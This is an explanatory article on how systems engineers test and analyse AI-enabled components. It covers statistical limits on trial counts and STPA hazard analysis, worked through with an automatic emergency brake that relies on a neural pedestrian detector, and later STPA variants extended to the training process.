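# Systems engineering methods for testing AI-enabled components

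## Why is a learned component hard to test?

Systems engineering is the discipline of designing and checking products made of many interacting parts, such as aircraft, cars, weapons and medical devices. Systems engineers decide what each part must do and gather evidence that the assembled product works safely. Many of these products now contain a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A typical example is a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images. Engineers call a product an AI-enabled system if it combines at least one learned component with ordinary hardware, software and people.

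The older methods have a very good record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a committee study by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, cites an airline-industry figure of 0.11 for the fatality risk per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person could fly every day for about 25,000 years, on average, before a fatal accident. Because of how these methods work, the committee does not think they will carry over unchanged to learned components.

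### From need to requirement to test

Take a car that brakes by itself for people on foot. The need is easy to state: the car should not run anyone over. Engineers turn the need into a requirement on the whole car, say that from 25 mph it must stop short of a pedestrian standing in its lane. Next they divide that requirement among the components. If the brakes can slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, stopping takes about 9 metres. If the camera, the computer and the brake hydraulics together use up half a second first, the car rolls another 5.6 metres. The detector therefore has to report the pedestrian from about 15 metres away, and each supplier has a number to meet. (The figures are invented; real programmes work the same way, with far more branches.)

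Testing then proceeds from the parts up to the whole car. Verification checks that something meets its specification. For example, a technician measures the brakes' deceleration on a track and times the computer on a bench. Validation checks that it does what its users need, and engineers validate the whole car last, on something like real streets. They draw the sequence as a V, with requirements descending on the left, construction at the bottom and tests ascending on the right, so that each test sits opposite the written requirement it checks. Alongside this work, engineers add a safeguard for each hazard, which is a state of the system that, in a worst-case environment, will lead to a loss such as an injury. They then show that the remaining risk is tolerable.

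Test results apply only to stated conditions. The operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the designers intend the system to work. For an automated driving system, it might be freeways in daytime and good weather. Passing every test within that domain does not show how the system would perform in a snowstorm at night.

Testing ordinary machines also relies on their behaving smoothly. A few dozen brake tests can represent millions of stops because an engineer who has measured the brakes at 20 and 30 mph has a good idea of what happens at 25. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for government test teams, treats this kind of interpolation as a precondition of comprehensive testing. Some behaviour does change suddenly, such as an aircraft's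 performance near the speed of sound, but engineers know from physics where to expect these changes.

### Where a learned component breaks the chain

A learned component is hard to test partly because its requirements are hard to state precisely. A brake supplier receives a number, but the team that builds a pedestrian detector receives only the word "pedestrian", and nobody knows how to turn that word into a condition on a few million pixel values. The National Academies raise the same difficulty about a car in an image. Developers instead collect pictures, have people draw a box around each pedestrian and label it, and train the network until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. The training examples then serve as the specification.

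A specification of that sort is always incomplete, since nobody can photograph every combination of person, street and light. It is also wrong wherever an annotator missed someone or drew the box badly, and it gives the tester no rule for new cases. In *Verification and Validation of Systems in Which AI is a Key Element*, an article in a systems engineering handbook, Laura Pullum cites a survey in which engineers listed this lack of an "oracle", a way to tell the right output for each input, among the attributes that make machine learning hard to engineer. A person can usually judge a single picture, but someone still has to decide, as a brake supplier does not, whether to count a man wheeling a bicycle, a child in a cardboard robot costume or a figure on an advertising poster.

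Testers also cannot rely on interpolating between tested inputs. The Department of Defense warns that very small changes in the input can produce sharply different outputs, so testers who cannot reproduce an input exactly may be unable to repeat a failure. Unacceptable behaviour may occur at scattered points throughout the operating range instead of at its edges, and for most learned components no theory predicts where. The National Academies describe a well-known example in which researchers added a pattern too faint for the eye to notice to a photograph of a school bus, and the image classifier AlexNet then labelled the bus an ostrich.

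Even without an attacker, a detail as ordinary as a strip of reflective tape can change a test's outcome. Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows That Two Auto Braking Systems Can't See People* (2025) describes the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's tests of automatic braking at 25 mph under three levels of light. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 hit the dummy every time it wore reflective strips, which people wear so that drivers will notice them. A Subaru Forester stopped in every trial but one. The AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, a news item about tests by the American motoring organisation of that name, reports that the effect of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, even though overall night-time avoidance had risen from zero in 2019 to 60 percent in 2025. Both organisations tested whole cars, so their results do not show whether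 the image detector or a later stage caused the misses.

With conventional software, a reviewer can read the code and trace each requirement to the lines that carry it out. A vision network may have hundreds of millions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and individually they have no plain meaning, so reading them will not reveal a gap in the coverage of pedestrians. The Department of Defense lists opacity and the high dimensionality of the parameter space as separate obstacles, but in practice both prevent inspection. Mathematical proof can partly make up for this. One tool, Neurify, verified safety properties of a network of 10,000 neurons, which is small but large enough for some safety-critical jobs. A proof also needs a precise statement of what to prove, and engineers lack the definition of a pedestrian that such a statement would require.

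A learned component also depends on its training data. Training reduces the average error over the whole data set, and a component can reach a low average by doing well on common cases and badly on rare ones. In *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, Frueh (2025) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the National Academies committee, who says that machine-learning researchers have generally looked at average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case. Networks also learn accidental patterns in the data. One system for telling bears from dogs treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Test pictures from the same source would have had the same snow, so they would have raised the score instead of exposing the fault.

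Conditions can also change after training. A medical imaging system trained on data from a university hospital may make more errors in a rural hospital, where the mix of patients is different. Designers can specify the permitted conditions in the operational design domain and have the system refuse to run outside them, but if the system uses a learned component to detect fog, that component will make errors too. Even inside the domain, new kinds of vehicles and obstacles keep appearing. The National Academies conclude that the validity of a learned component depends on the assumption that its training data vary in every way that will matter later, and that nobody can check this assumption before deployment.

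Suppose developers find that a network detects cyclists poorly at dusk, and they retrain it with more pictures of them. In ordinary software, an engineer can often show that a change to one module leaves the others alone. A network uses the same parameters to detect cyclists and pedestrians, at dusk and at noon, so retraining may alter its performance on any of these. Pullum includes this problem, usually summarized as "change anything, change everything". A network with frozen parameters will not change by itself in service, although its environment may change. But the Department of Defense expects a rapid pace of changes, and some components go on learning in use. The Department says that "fixed test configurations are a thing of the past". Test results therefore apply to the version tested, which may be older than the one in the field.

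### How many clean trials are enough?

All of this would matter less if testers could simply run the component often enough. The arithmetic is discouraging.

Let *p* be the unknown chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The tester asks how large *p* could be before such a clean record would become surprising, where "surprising" by convention means a chance below 5 percent. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and solving for *p* gives the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

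$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The short form works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials, all clean | Failure rate could still be as high as | Reliability shown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 299 | 1% | 99% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 99.9999999% |

Twenty runs without a failure show only about 86 percent reliability, even though they make a convincing demonstration. To support a claim of 1 failure in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 if one of them fails. A track crew that manages 50 trials a day would need 600 working days to complete 30,000 trials. If the developers retrain the network during that time, the tester must, strictly speaking, restart the count.

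The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they come from the real conditions of use, in the right proportions. A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 30,000 frames in 17 minutes, but these are not independent trials, because most are near-copies of the frame before. Even when both conditions hold, the bound applies only to the average failure rate. If one encounter in a thousand involves a pedestrian in reflective clothing at night, a representative set of 30,000 trials contains about 30 such encounters. A component that passes all 30 could still have a failure rate of 9.5 percent in that situation.

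Learned components fall far short of the reliability that safety engineers want. The National Academies compare 97 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, with a common safety target of one error in a billion, and judge that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. The comparison is loose, since the ImageNet figure is per picture and safety targets are often per hour of operation, but the error rates differ by a factor of thirty million, which is too much for the difference in units to explain.

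Engineers get most of their confidence in a conventional part, such as a flight computer, from a written specification, readable code and known physics. Trials confirm what they already have good reason to believe, so no aircraft maker runs three billion of them. Much of that other evidence is missing for a learned component, and engineers have to rely on trials for confidence that trials alone could never provide.

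### Component accuracy and system safety

Even a well-measured error rate for the component is not enough to determine whether the system is safe. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical case of a detector that samples the air for chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only the share of attacks detected, the developers will train the model to avoid missed attacks with little regard for false alarms. If the device takes a sample every minute and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of them, it will raise about 14 false alarms a day. After repeatedly putting on masks for nothing, soldiers will respond more slowly or switch the detector off, so its high detection rate will not protect them in a real attack.

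A mediocre component can also be part of a safe system. If a car's detector cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car can slow down and collect more images. This depends on the detector's uncertainty estimates being calibrated, meaning that outputs marked 99 percent certain are right 99 times in 100. Designers can also add radar and lidar, a laser ranging sensor. If six detectors each missed 3 percent of pedestrians and their failures were independent, all six would miss the same pedestrian less than once in a billion times. But bad weather or a shared gap in the training data would make several of them fail together, and engineers cannot work out how often from the detectors' separate scores.

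The National Academies discuss rebuilding the V-model around scenarios. Designers would divide the operational domain into a catalogue of situations, such as a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, and demand lower error rates where a mistake would do more harm. They would use a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the amount of training data, to estimate how many examples each target needs. A separate verification team would write its own data requirements and gather its own pictures, making the test set less likely to contain the same snow as the training set. This seems sensible, but somebody still has to decide which situations belong in the catalogue and work out how a missed pedestrian, a false alarm or a late report affects the rest of the car. Three approaches from systems engineering are relevant to that work.

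Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem. Analysts map who or what commands each part of the system and what feedback each part returns, then look for commands that could lead to a hazard. For the braking car, they would ask what happens if the brake controller releases the brakes because the detector has lost a pedestrian for half a second, even though every part meets its specification.

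Model-based systems engineering (MBSE) keeps requirements, structure, behaviour and tests in one linked formal model instead of in separate documents. When developers retrain the detector, engineers can follow the links to find the requirements and test results that the change affects.

Digital engineering uses connected models, simulations and data as the shared record of a system throughout its life. An engineer could use this record to compare the streets where the test team tried the detector with the streets where customers now drive.

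## How does systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) look for hazards?

Hazard analysis tries to identify how accidents could happen before they do, so every method relies on a theory of what causes them. STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which MIT engineer Nancy Leveson set out in the 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. According to STAMP, accidents come from inadequate control, meaning that someone or something should have kept the system within safe limits, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft, and did not. This can happen because a part breaks, or because several parts that all work as designed interact in a way that nobody planned for.

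NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which crashed in 1999, is the standard example of such an interaction. Sensors in its legs were supposed to signal touchdown so that the computer could shut off the descent engines. The legs probably shook as they unfolded in mid-air, which made the sensors briefly signal a landing, and the computer shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, explain that the false signals were expected behaviour, but the software requirements did not mention them. The software engineers had also set the program to start early, to even out the load on the processor. Thomas (2025), in the training slides *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, notes that the vibration was within the sensors' design limits and that the computer followed its specification. More reliable parts would therefore not have helped. Leveson (2013), in *An STPA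 Primer*, explains that perfectly reliable software can still be unsafe, because it will reliably carry out a bad requirement.

Three older methods start from failures or deviations. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each component can fail and works forward to the consequences. Fault tree analysis (FTA) starts with an unwanted event and works backward, through a diagram of "and" and "or" branches, to the combinations of failures that would produce it. A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to each quantity in a design, such as the flow in a pipe, and asks what each deviation would cause. Leveson and Thomas object that all three assume a chain of events, each directly causing the next, and so tend to miss accidents like the lander's. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, by Carlucci, Fillingham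 and colleagues (2026), who work outside MIT, sets the three methods aside for similar reasons. An FMEA of a braking car could still include "detector misses pedestrian", however, so the methods differ mainly in where the analyst looks first, which in STPA is at the commands.

The *Handbook* divides STPA into four steps. The example here is a car with a human driver and an automatic emergency brake that uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. It borrows from two published analyses of emergency brakes. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) covers a car with a driver, and *Safety and Security Analysis of AEB for L4 Autonomous Vehicle Using STPA* (Sharma, Flores and colleagues, 2019) covers a driverless one. Any figures in the example that come from neither paper are invented.

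### Step 1: losses and hazards

The analysis begins by identifying losses, which are any outcomes that stakeholders will not accept. For the car, these are death or injury to anyone in or near it, and damage to the car or other property. Gautham and colleagues add loss of reputation. The *Handbook* allows this, along with losses such as a failed mission or a data leak.

Next come the hazards, and two will do for this example:

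- The car comes closer to a person or object than its minimum safe distance.
- The car slows so abruptly that it injures its occupants or the driver behind cannot avoid it.

The *Handbook* says that a hazard must be a condition of the whole system that designers can do something about. Darkness is not a hazard, because no car designer controls it. "The detector misses a pedestrian" is not one either, because it describes one component and is only a possible cause of a hazard. Listing it would focus analysts on the network before they had asked what else could bring the car too close to a person. The *Handbook* also advises against using the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since the list of hazards is supposed to define what unsafe means. Gautham and colleagues go against this advice with "unsafe headway distance", although their simulation later gives it a value of 2.4 metres.

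Drawing up the list takes more judgement than you would expect from the rules. Sharma and colleagues first sorted obstacles into stationary and moving ones. Then they thought of a dustbin that the wind sets rolling, and ended up asking whether an object can move at all.

Analysts then invert each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system. For example, the car must keep at least the minimum safe distance from people and objects. Analysts usually add a second constraint in case the first is violated. If the car does come too close, it must detect this and act to prevent or reduce the harm.

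### Step 2: the control structure

Analysts next draw the system's commands and feedback in a diagram called the control structure. Controllers with the most authority go at the top and the physical process at the bottom, so commands run down the page and feedback runs up.

In the example, the driver is at the top. The driver steers, works the pedals and can switch off the emergency brake, and gets feedback from the view of the road, the dashboard and a collision warning. Two automatic controllers are below the driver. The brake controller receives the car's speed and a list of pedestrians with their positions. It sends commands to the brakes, and sends the speed controller a message whenever it is braking. The speed controller works the throttle. The brakes, the throttle and the moving car are at the bottom.

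The neural network produces the list of pedestrians but issues no commands, so it belongs on the feedback path from the road to the brake controller. The *Handbook* suggests leaving sensors out of the first diagram. The network then appears only as an upward arrow labeled "pedestrian positions" until step 4. This nearly hides the least predictable part of the car, but it means analysts decide what information the controller needs before they ask whether a camera and a network can supply it.

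Every controller has a control algorithm, a rule for choosing commands, and a process model, a representation of the thing it controls. The brake controller's process model is a few stored values, such as "speed 25 mph" and "lane clear". A person's process model is usually called a mental model. A process model can be wrong even when the controller is working properly. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not trigger, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots assumed that the reversers would deploy as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment.

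Analysts can also extend the diagram upward to include the manufacturer that sends out software updates and the regulator above it. Drawing the diagram is sometimes enough to reveal a gap. For example, the structure just described has no arrow carrying information about light levels to the brake controller.

### Step 3: unsafe control actions

Braking hard can save a pedestrian or cause a rear-end collision, depending on the situation. An unsafe control action is a command, or the absence of one, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The *Handbook* gives four types, and analysts go through all four for every command in the diagram. For the command "brake", the result might look like this:

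| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The controller does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the lane and the car is about to run out of stopping distance | Too close to a person |
| Given | The controller commands full braking when the lane is clear and another car is close behind | Abrupt slowing |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The controller commands braking only after the car has passed the last point from which it could stop | Too close to a person |
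| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller releases the brakes while the car is still moving towards a pedestrian in its lane | Too close to a person |

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. Analysts do not always agree on which type a case belongs to. The *Handbook* classifies braking that is too weak as "given", while Gautham and colleagues classify it as "not given". This matters little as long as the analysis includes the case. The bigger limitation is that only the types are complete. Analysts still have to think of the contexts, which for a brake command include anything that can appear on a street.

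The wording of the context matters a great deal when the feedback comes from a learned component. The *Handbook* requires the context to describe the true state of the world, not what the controller has recorded. Sharma and colleagues follow this rule, treating a missing brake command as unsafe whenever the car is closer to an obstacle than the distance at which it must brake to avoid a collision. In Gautham and colleagues' context for automatic emergency braking (AEB), the object is approaching and the "AEB detects an imminent collision". Read literally, this excludes anyone the sensors miss, which is people's main worry about a learned detector.

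Analysts keep the row in the table even though the driver might notice the pedestrian and brake, because STPA is a worst-case analysis and a safeguard may fail. They then invert each row into a constraint on the controller. The top row becomes the constraint that the controller must command braking when a pedestrian is in the lane and the car is about to run out of stopping distance.

### Step 4: tracing a missed pedestrian

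A loss scenario is an account of the causes that could produce an unsafe control action, or could produce the hazard even though the controller gave the right command. Thomas sorts scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop the trouble starts. Applied to the missing brake command, they are:

- **Controller:** the pedestrian is on the list, and the controller still does not brake.
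- **Feedback:** the pedestrian is in the lane, but the information reaching the controller does not show it.
- **Control path:** the controller commands braking, but the command does not reach the brakes.
- **Controlled process:** the brakes receive the command, but the car does not slow down, perhaps because the road is icy.

Suppose the car is travelling at 25 mph on an unlit road and a person in a dark coat is standing in its lane. According to the figures in the previous section, the detector has to report the person from about 15 metres away. The analyst starts with the missing brake command and works backward to its possible causes.

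The controller did not brake because its algorithm commands braking only when the process model contains a pedestrian in the lane, and the process model read "lane clear". It read "lane clear" because the detector's list was empty. The network had given the dark shape a score of 0.3 for being a person, and the designers had set it to report nothing below 0.5 to limit false alarms. The car therefore kept its speed until it was too late to stop. Apart from the low score, every step went as the designers intended.

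In the closest published case, from Sharma and colleagues' analysis, the software miscalculates an object's predicted path, so the controller sends no brake command even though the object is too close. They list inadequate image processing as a possible cause.

An analyst should also ask what lies behind the low score, including why an empty list was treated as "lane clear" and why the manufacturer had not found the problem. In this design, the detector sends the same message when nobody is there and when the picture is too dark to tell. When the detector misses someone, it triggers neither a warning nor braking, so the developers are unlikely to hear about it unless there is a crash. This is missing feedback too, one level further up the control structure. The *Handbook* asks for the whole story because a bare list of factors, such as "threshold too high" and "poor light", would hide how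 they combine. Leveson and Thomas warn that such a list would reduce the exercise to an FMEA.

The constraint from step 3 said that the controller must brake for a pedestrian in the lane. It is correct, but it amounts to asking for a perfect detector. The scenario leads to constraints that engineers can build and test:

- The controller must not record the lane as clear when the light is too poor for the detector to have been proven in it.
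- In such light, the car must either warn the driver that it may not brake for pedestrians or keep to a speed at which it can stop within the detector's proven range.
- The car must record each occasion when the driver brakes hard and the detector's list is empty, and the developers must review these records.

The speed in the middle constraint follows from the same half-second delay and braking rate as before. If tests in that light have shown reliable detection only out to 10 metres, the highest permissible speed *v*, in metres per second, satisfies

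$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 7} = 10$$

which gives about 8.8 metres per second, or 20 mph.

Engineers can apply these constraints without looking inside the network, but they need a measurement of the light, which means adding the arrow that was missing from the diagram. The constraints protect only against misses associated with poor light. If the network fails to detect someone at noon because of an unusual costume, the light sensor will not help.

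### Step 4 again, with every part working

The bottom row of the table, in which the controller releases the brakes too soon, can come about without any part breaking its specification.

Suppose one team builds the detector and another builds the brake controller. The detector's specification allows it to lose track of a pedestrian for up to half a second, because any vision network occasionally loses people when they turn or pass behind a signpost. The controller's specification requires it to release the brakes once the list of detected pedestrians has been empty for a tenth of a second, or three frames of video, so that the car does not keep braking for a pedestrian who does not exist.

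Now the car, again at 25 mph, detects a pedestrian just in time to stop and starts to brake. After the car has braked for 0.4 seconds, the detector loses the pedestrian. A tenth of a second later, the controller releases the brakes, with the car still doing 17 mph, 4.2 metres from the pedestrian. The detector finds the pedestrian again 0.4 seconds after the release, and the controller brakes at once. But the car has rolled 3.1 metres in the meantime, and it hits the pedestrian at nearly 15 mph, whereas it would have stopped in time if the controller had kept braking.

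The fault behind the half-second gap lies in the relation between the two numbers rather than in the detector. The detector team and the controller team could each say that their component met its specification, and neither was responsible for how the two numbers fit together. The gap between the Mars lander's legs and its software was of the same sort.

Reversing the unsafe action gives the constraint that the controller must not release the brakes while the car is moving towards a pedestrian in its lane. The scenario adds a constraint on the interface, which is that the controller must wait longer before releasing the brakes than the longest gap the detector's specification allows. But if the wait increases from a tenth of a second to just over half a second, every false alarm will hold the brakes on for another 0.4 seconds and slow the car by a further 6 mph. This worsens the problem in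 the second row of the table, since another vehicle may be close behind. The analysis reveals this conflict between two constraints, but the engineers still have to resolve it, for example by having radar confirm that the lane is clear.

Gautham and colleagues describe a similar interaction. The brake controller applies the brakes and sends its status message, but the speed controller keeps the throttle open, so the car brakes and accelerates at once. They give three possible causes: the speed controller was not designed to release the throttle on that message, the message arrives late, or the brake controller does not update it. Only the first clearly involves no malfunction. They simulated the third by injecting a fault, and the gap to the object ahead fell to 1.9 metres, below the 2.4 metres they required. The simulation shows that the hazard can occur in their model of the car, but not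 that an accident can happen without a malfunction.

### Probabilities, stopping and the network itself

STPA does not supply probabilities, so a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten would produce the same row in the table as one that misses one in ten million. Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out deliberately. They argue that one can assign a probability only to events that follow a statistical pattern, which software and human errors do not, and that people are bad at estimating the likelihood of rare events. This argument seems weaker for a learned detector than for ordinary code, because testers can measure how often a detector misses people under stated conditions. Establishing a low rate takes a great many trials, however, as the previous section showed. Anyone deciding whether the remaining risk is tolerable will want that rate and will have to get it from another source.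 Analysts can at least rank their findings by the severity of the losses they lead to. The Finnish research centre VTT covers prioritization in its guide to STPA, but as an extension to the four steps.

It is also hard to know when to stop adding scenarios. Sharma and colleagues drew up twelve, found after three that the causes had begun to repeat, and dropped the more detailed ones. That was practical, but the repetition may be partly due to their procedure, which took causes from a fixed table of four (spoofing, component failure, unmet electrical requirements and communication failure). A neural network that gives a wrong answer without malfunctioning does not fit well into any of these categories.

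Thomas devised the four classes partly because users complained that "the scenario process feels ad-hoc", and lists "clear exit criteria" as one of their advantages. Reviewers can check that each unsafe control action has scenarios in all four classes, and for the controller class there is a rule to stop at the controller's boundary. But within a class, the refined causes come from asking experts or working through a generic model of a controller, and there is no guarantee that anyone will think of the dark coat. Thomas also reports that the new procedure has found overlooked scenarios in every project so far. This is encouraging, but it also suggests that a team can easily believe an analysis is finished when it is not. Carlucci and colleagues say that different analysts would plausibly arrive at different control structures and hazards, and they regard this as normal for qualitative methods.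 They think STPA still relies on such judgements but makes them open to checking.

Finally, an analyst can use the four steps to trace the missed pedestrian to a score of 0.3, but not to explain why the network gave that score. The analyst can suggest reasons, such as too few night-time pictures in the training data or a camera exposure that turned the coat into background, but cannot tell which is right using STPA alone. Some researchers have since extended the method to cover data and training. With the basic version, engineers can work out that the car must not rely on its detector in poor light. To find out what went wrong inside the detector, they have to experiment on the network, for instance by gradually brightening the same picture and noting when the score passes 0.5.

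## How has STPA been changed to suit learned components?

Standard STPA traced the missed pedestrian back to a score of 0.3 and stopped there. Analysts draw the detector as a single box or arrow, and they mostly study the car while it is driving. But the low score may result from a choice somebody made months earlier. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) attributes a model's weaknesses to limits in its training data or its architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers), and a diagram of the moving car includes neither.

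In a master's thesis, Zimmermann applied STPA to Openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and found the neural network hard to express in loss scenarios because it was a black box. Behaviour that changes over time without leading directly to a loss was especially hard to express.

Few analysts had applied STPA to the development of learned components as well as to the running system. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components, mostly vehicles. Its summary table lists a model of the development process for only two of the papers, and test cases as an output of only four. A paper without test cases may still contain constraints that a tester could use, but someone else has to turn them into tests. More recent work often leaves out development too. *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security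 Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) excludes failures in the machine-learning lifecycle from its scope. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) adds AI-related prompts to the search for causes, but only for a system in operation.

Adapting STPA is worth the trouble only if it leads engineers to problems that ordinary robustness tests would miss. In a robustness test, engineers alter the inputs, for example by adding noise, fog or darkness to the test pictures, and measure how far performance drops. The tests are fairly inexpensive and produce numerical results, which STPA does not.

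### Training as a control problem

One common adaptation extends the control structure to include development. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) gives an example from the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises US space programmes. It analyses software that reads managers' weekly reports and flags bad news common to several customers. One of the software's two models judges whether a paragraph is negative. In the paper's diagram, that model's developer is a controller and tuning the model is the controlled process. The developer's commands are the tuning criteria, and the feedback is the training results. The developer's process model is the false-positive rate that the model has supposedly achieved.

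Once analysts have drawn training as a control loop, they can apply the four types of unsafe control action to it. For the pedestrian detector, the results might include these invented examples:

- **Not given:** the data team does not order pictures of unlit roads, although the operational design domain includes them.
- **Given:** an engineer approves a retrained network that has become worse at detecting people in dark clothing.
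- **Too late:** the team corrects the labelling instructions after the annotators have finished.
- **Stopped too soon:** the developer ends training while detection in poor light is still improving.

Analysts then look for loss scenarios in the usual way. Suppose the data team ordered no pictures of unlit roads because its own report showed that night was well covered. The report counted every picture taken after 8 pm as night, and most of those came from streets with lamps. The team's process model was wrong, just as the brake controller's was when it recorded "lane clear". The resulting constraint is that the report must count pedestrians by measured light level rather than time of day. A robustness test with darkened pictures would probably have exposed the weak detection but not the misleading report, which could lead the team to repeat the mistake the next time it gathered data.

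Qi, Dong and colleagues build this idea into a method called DeepSTPA, which they introduce alongside their survey. Analysts draw control loops for the stages of the machine-learning lifecycle as well as for the running system, then search all of them for unsafe control actions and their causes. Qi, Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on an automatic emergency brake, for which they list five unsafe control actions. They also use this example to compare DeepSTPA with standard STPA, but they rate six attributes in words and don't count hazards. The comparison therefore shows that the new diagram has a wider scope, but not how many additional hazards it helped analysts find.

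*UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies STPA to five stages: information gathering, data preparation, training, verification and deployment. Its case study is a driving function that steers, accelerates and brakes on highways. In the first stage, for instance, developers may design an incomplete set of road scenes, which then biases the training data. Kou and colleagues write that standard STPA would have missed most of their examples, but this follows from their assumption that standard STPA covers only the finished car. They also rate both methods "high" for cost and time, which is hard to believe when one covers five stages instead of one.

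The assumption matters because the *STPA Handbook* already lets analysts extend the diagram upward to the manufacturer. Crombie and Byrne reached the training process using ordinary STPA. From 13 control structures they derived 69 scenarios that lead to unsafe control actions and 86 in which the problem lies in carrying out the command or in the controlled process. (The slides' breakdown of the 69 adds up to 83, so some scenarios may appear under two headings.) Many of the more than 100 mitigations they proposed are sound management practices, such as peer reviews and staffing. Most developers would have thought of the AI-specific ones they single out, choosing suitable training data and monitoring the model's inputs, without the analysis.

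DeepSTPA and UniSTPA are therefore best understood as ready-made diagrams that help analysts remember to look at development. They are still useful, because few of the surveyed papers had looked at it.

Some evidence from real projects suggests that the wider diagram exposes organizational gaps. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA into a guideline called PHASE by working through three cases: an early-warning system for sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump whose doses a learning algorithm adjusts, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. They drew nine control diagrams. Across the cases, model developers often used data sets that another group had assembled earlier, with no feedback loop between the two groups. Robustness testing can measure the damage from a poor data set, but it cannot reveal that the feedback loop is missing.

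For the insulin pump analysis alone, the lead author met two researchers every month for eight months. The same author did all three analyses and the co-authors reviewed them, so the study cannot show whether another analyst would have found the same gaps. Rismani and colleagues recommend that several analysts apply the guideline separately and compare their lists.

### Inside the network

DeepSTPA also adds control loops at the level of the network's layers. A vision network processes an image in layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. The aim is to trace an error to the layer where it began.

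STPA relies on engineers knowing what each component is for. A brake controller must brake for pedestrians, so an analyst can say in advance which of its commands would be unsafe. The twentieth layer of a vision network has no function specified in advance. Its function comes from training, and an analyst who cannot say what the layer should output cannot say which outputs would be unsafe. After a failure, engineers can learn something by comparing the layer's outputs on similar images, but they are then running experiments and using STPA mainly to record the results.

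The method works better on larger modules. The driving system that Kou and colleagues analyse has modules for perception, for navigation, and for prediction and planning, with explicit interfaces between them. "The perception module omits a vehicle that is cutting in" is a meaningful unsafe action, and an engineer can check for it at the interface. This would help to distinguish collisions in which the car never detected the other vehicle from those in which it detected the vehicle but planned badly. A robustness test that records only collisions would count both as the same failure.

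Developers train these modules jointly to produce good driving, so the perception module may learn to pass on information in whatever form helps the planner. An output that looks wrong to a person may therefore be harmless. Engineers would have to test the interface between the modules before relying on such a diagram.

### HILLS: guide words for data and layers

Some of DeepSTPA's developers had earlier adapted a different method, HAZOP, and its guide words in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022). They considered HAZOP easier to conduct and clearer to communicate than STPA, which they left for later work. Their method, HILLS, covers three levels: the whole system, the machine-learning lifecycle, and the inside of the model.

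Analysts first divide each level into nodes, such as "labelling" or "data transmission". Then they combine guide words with each node's attributes to get deviations, and list the consequence, cause and remedy for each. Some old guide words need new meanings. For example, "less" means too little data in HILLS, whereas it could mean too little liquid in a chemical plant. Qi, Conmy and colleagues also add five guide words: wrong, invalid, incomplete, incapable (for data that annotators cannot label) and perturbed (for data that an attacker has altered).

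They tried HILLS on an underwater robot that uses a camera and an object-detection network to find its dock. These are examples from the three levels, slightly reworded:

| Level | Node | Deviation | Consequence | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Data from camera to classifier | No action | Erratic path | The camera briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a backup |
| Lifecycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | An annotator makes a mistake | Check the labels |
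| Inside the model | Feature extraction | Wrong extraction | Loss of image information | Unsuitable setting in a pooling layer, which condenses the image | Choose another type of pooling |

The labelling row shows where HILLS goes beyond robustness testing. If annotators mislabel the test pictures in the same way as the training pictures, a network that has learned the mistake will score well. Adding fog to those pictures will not reveal the mistake, so someone has to check the labels. The camera row is also useful because its remedy is a second source of information rather than a better network.

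The entries for the inside of the model are much weaker. Another row there lists too few layers as a cause of wrong outputs and adding layers as the remedy. This textbook advice would apply to almost any network, and the analysis doesn't show that it applies here.

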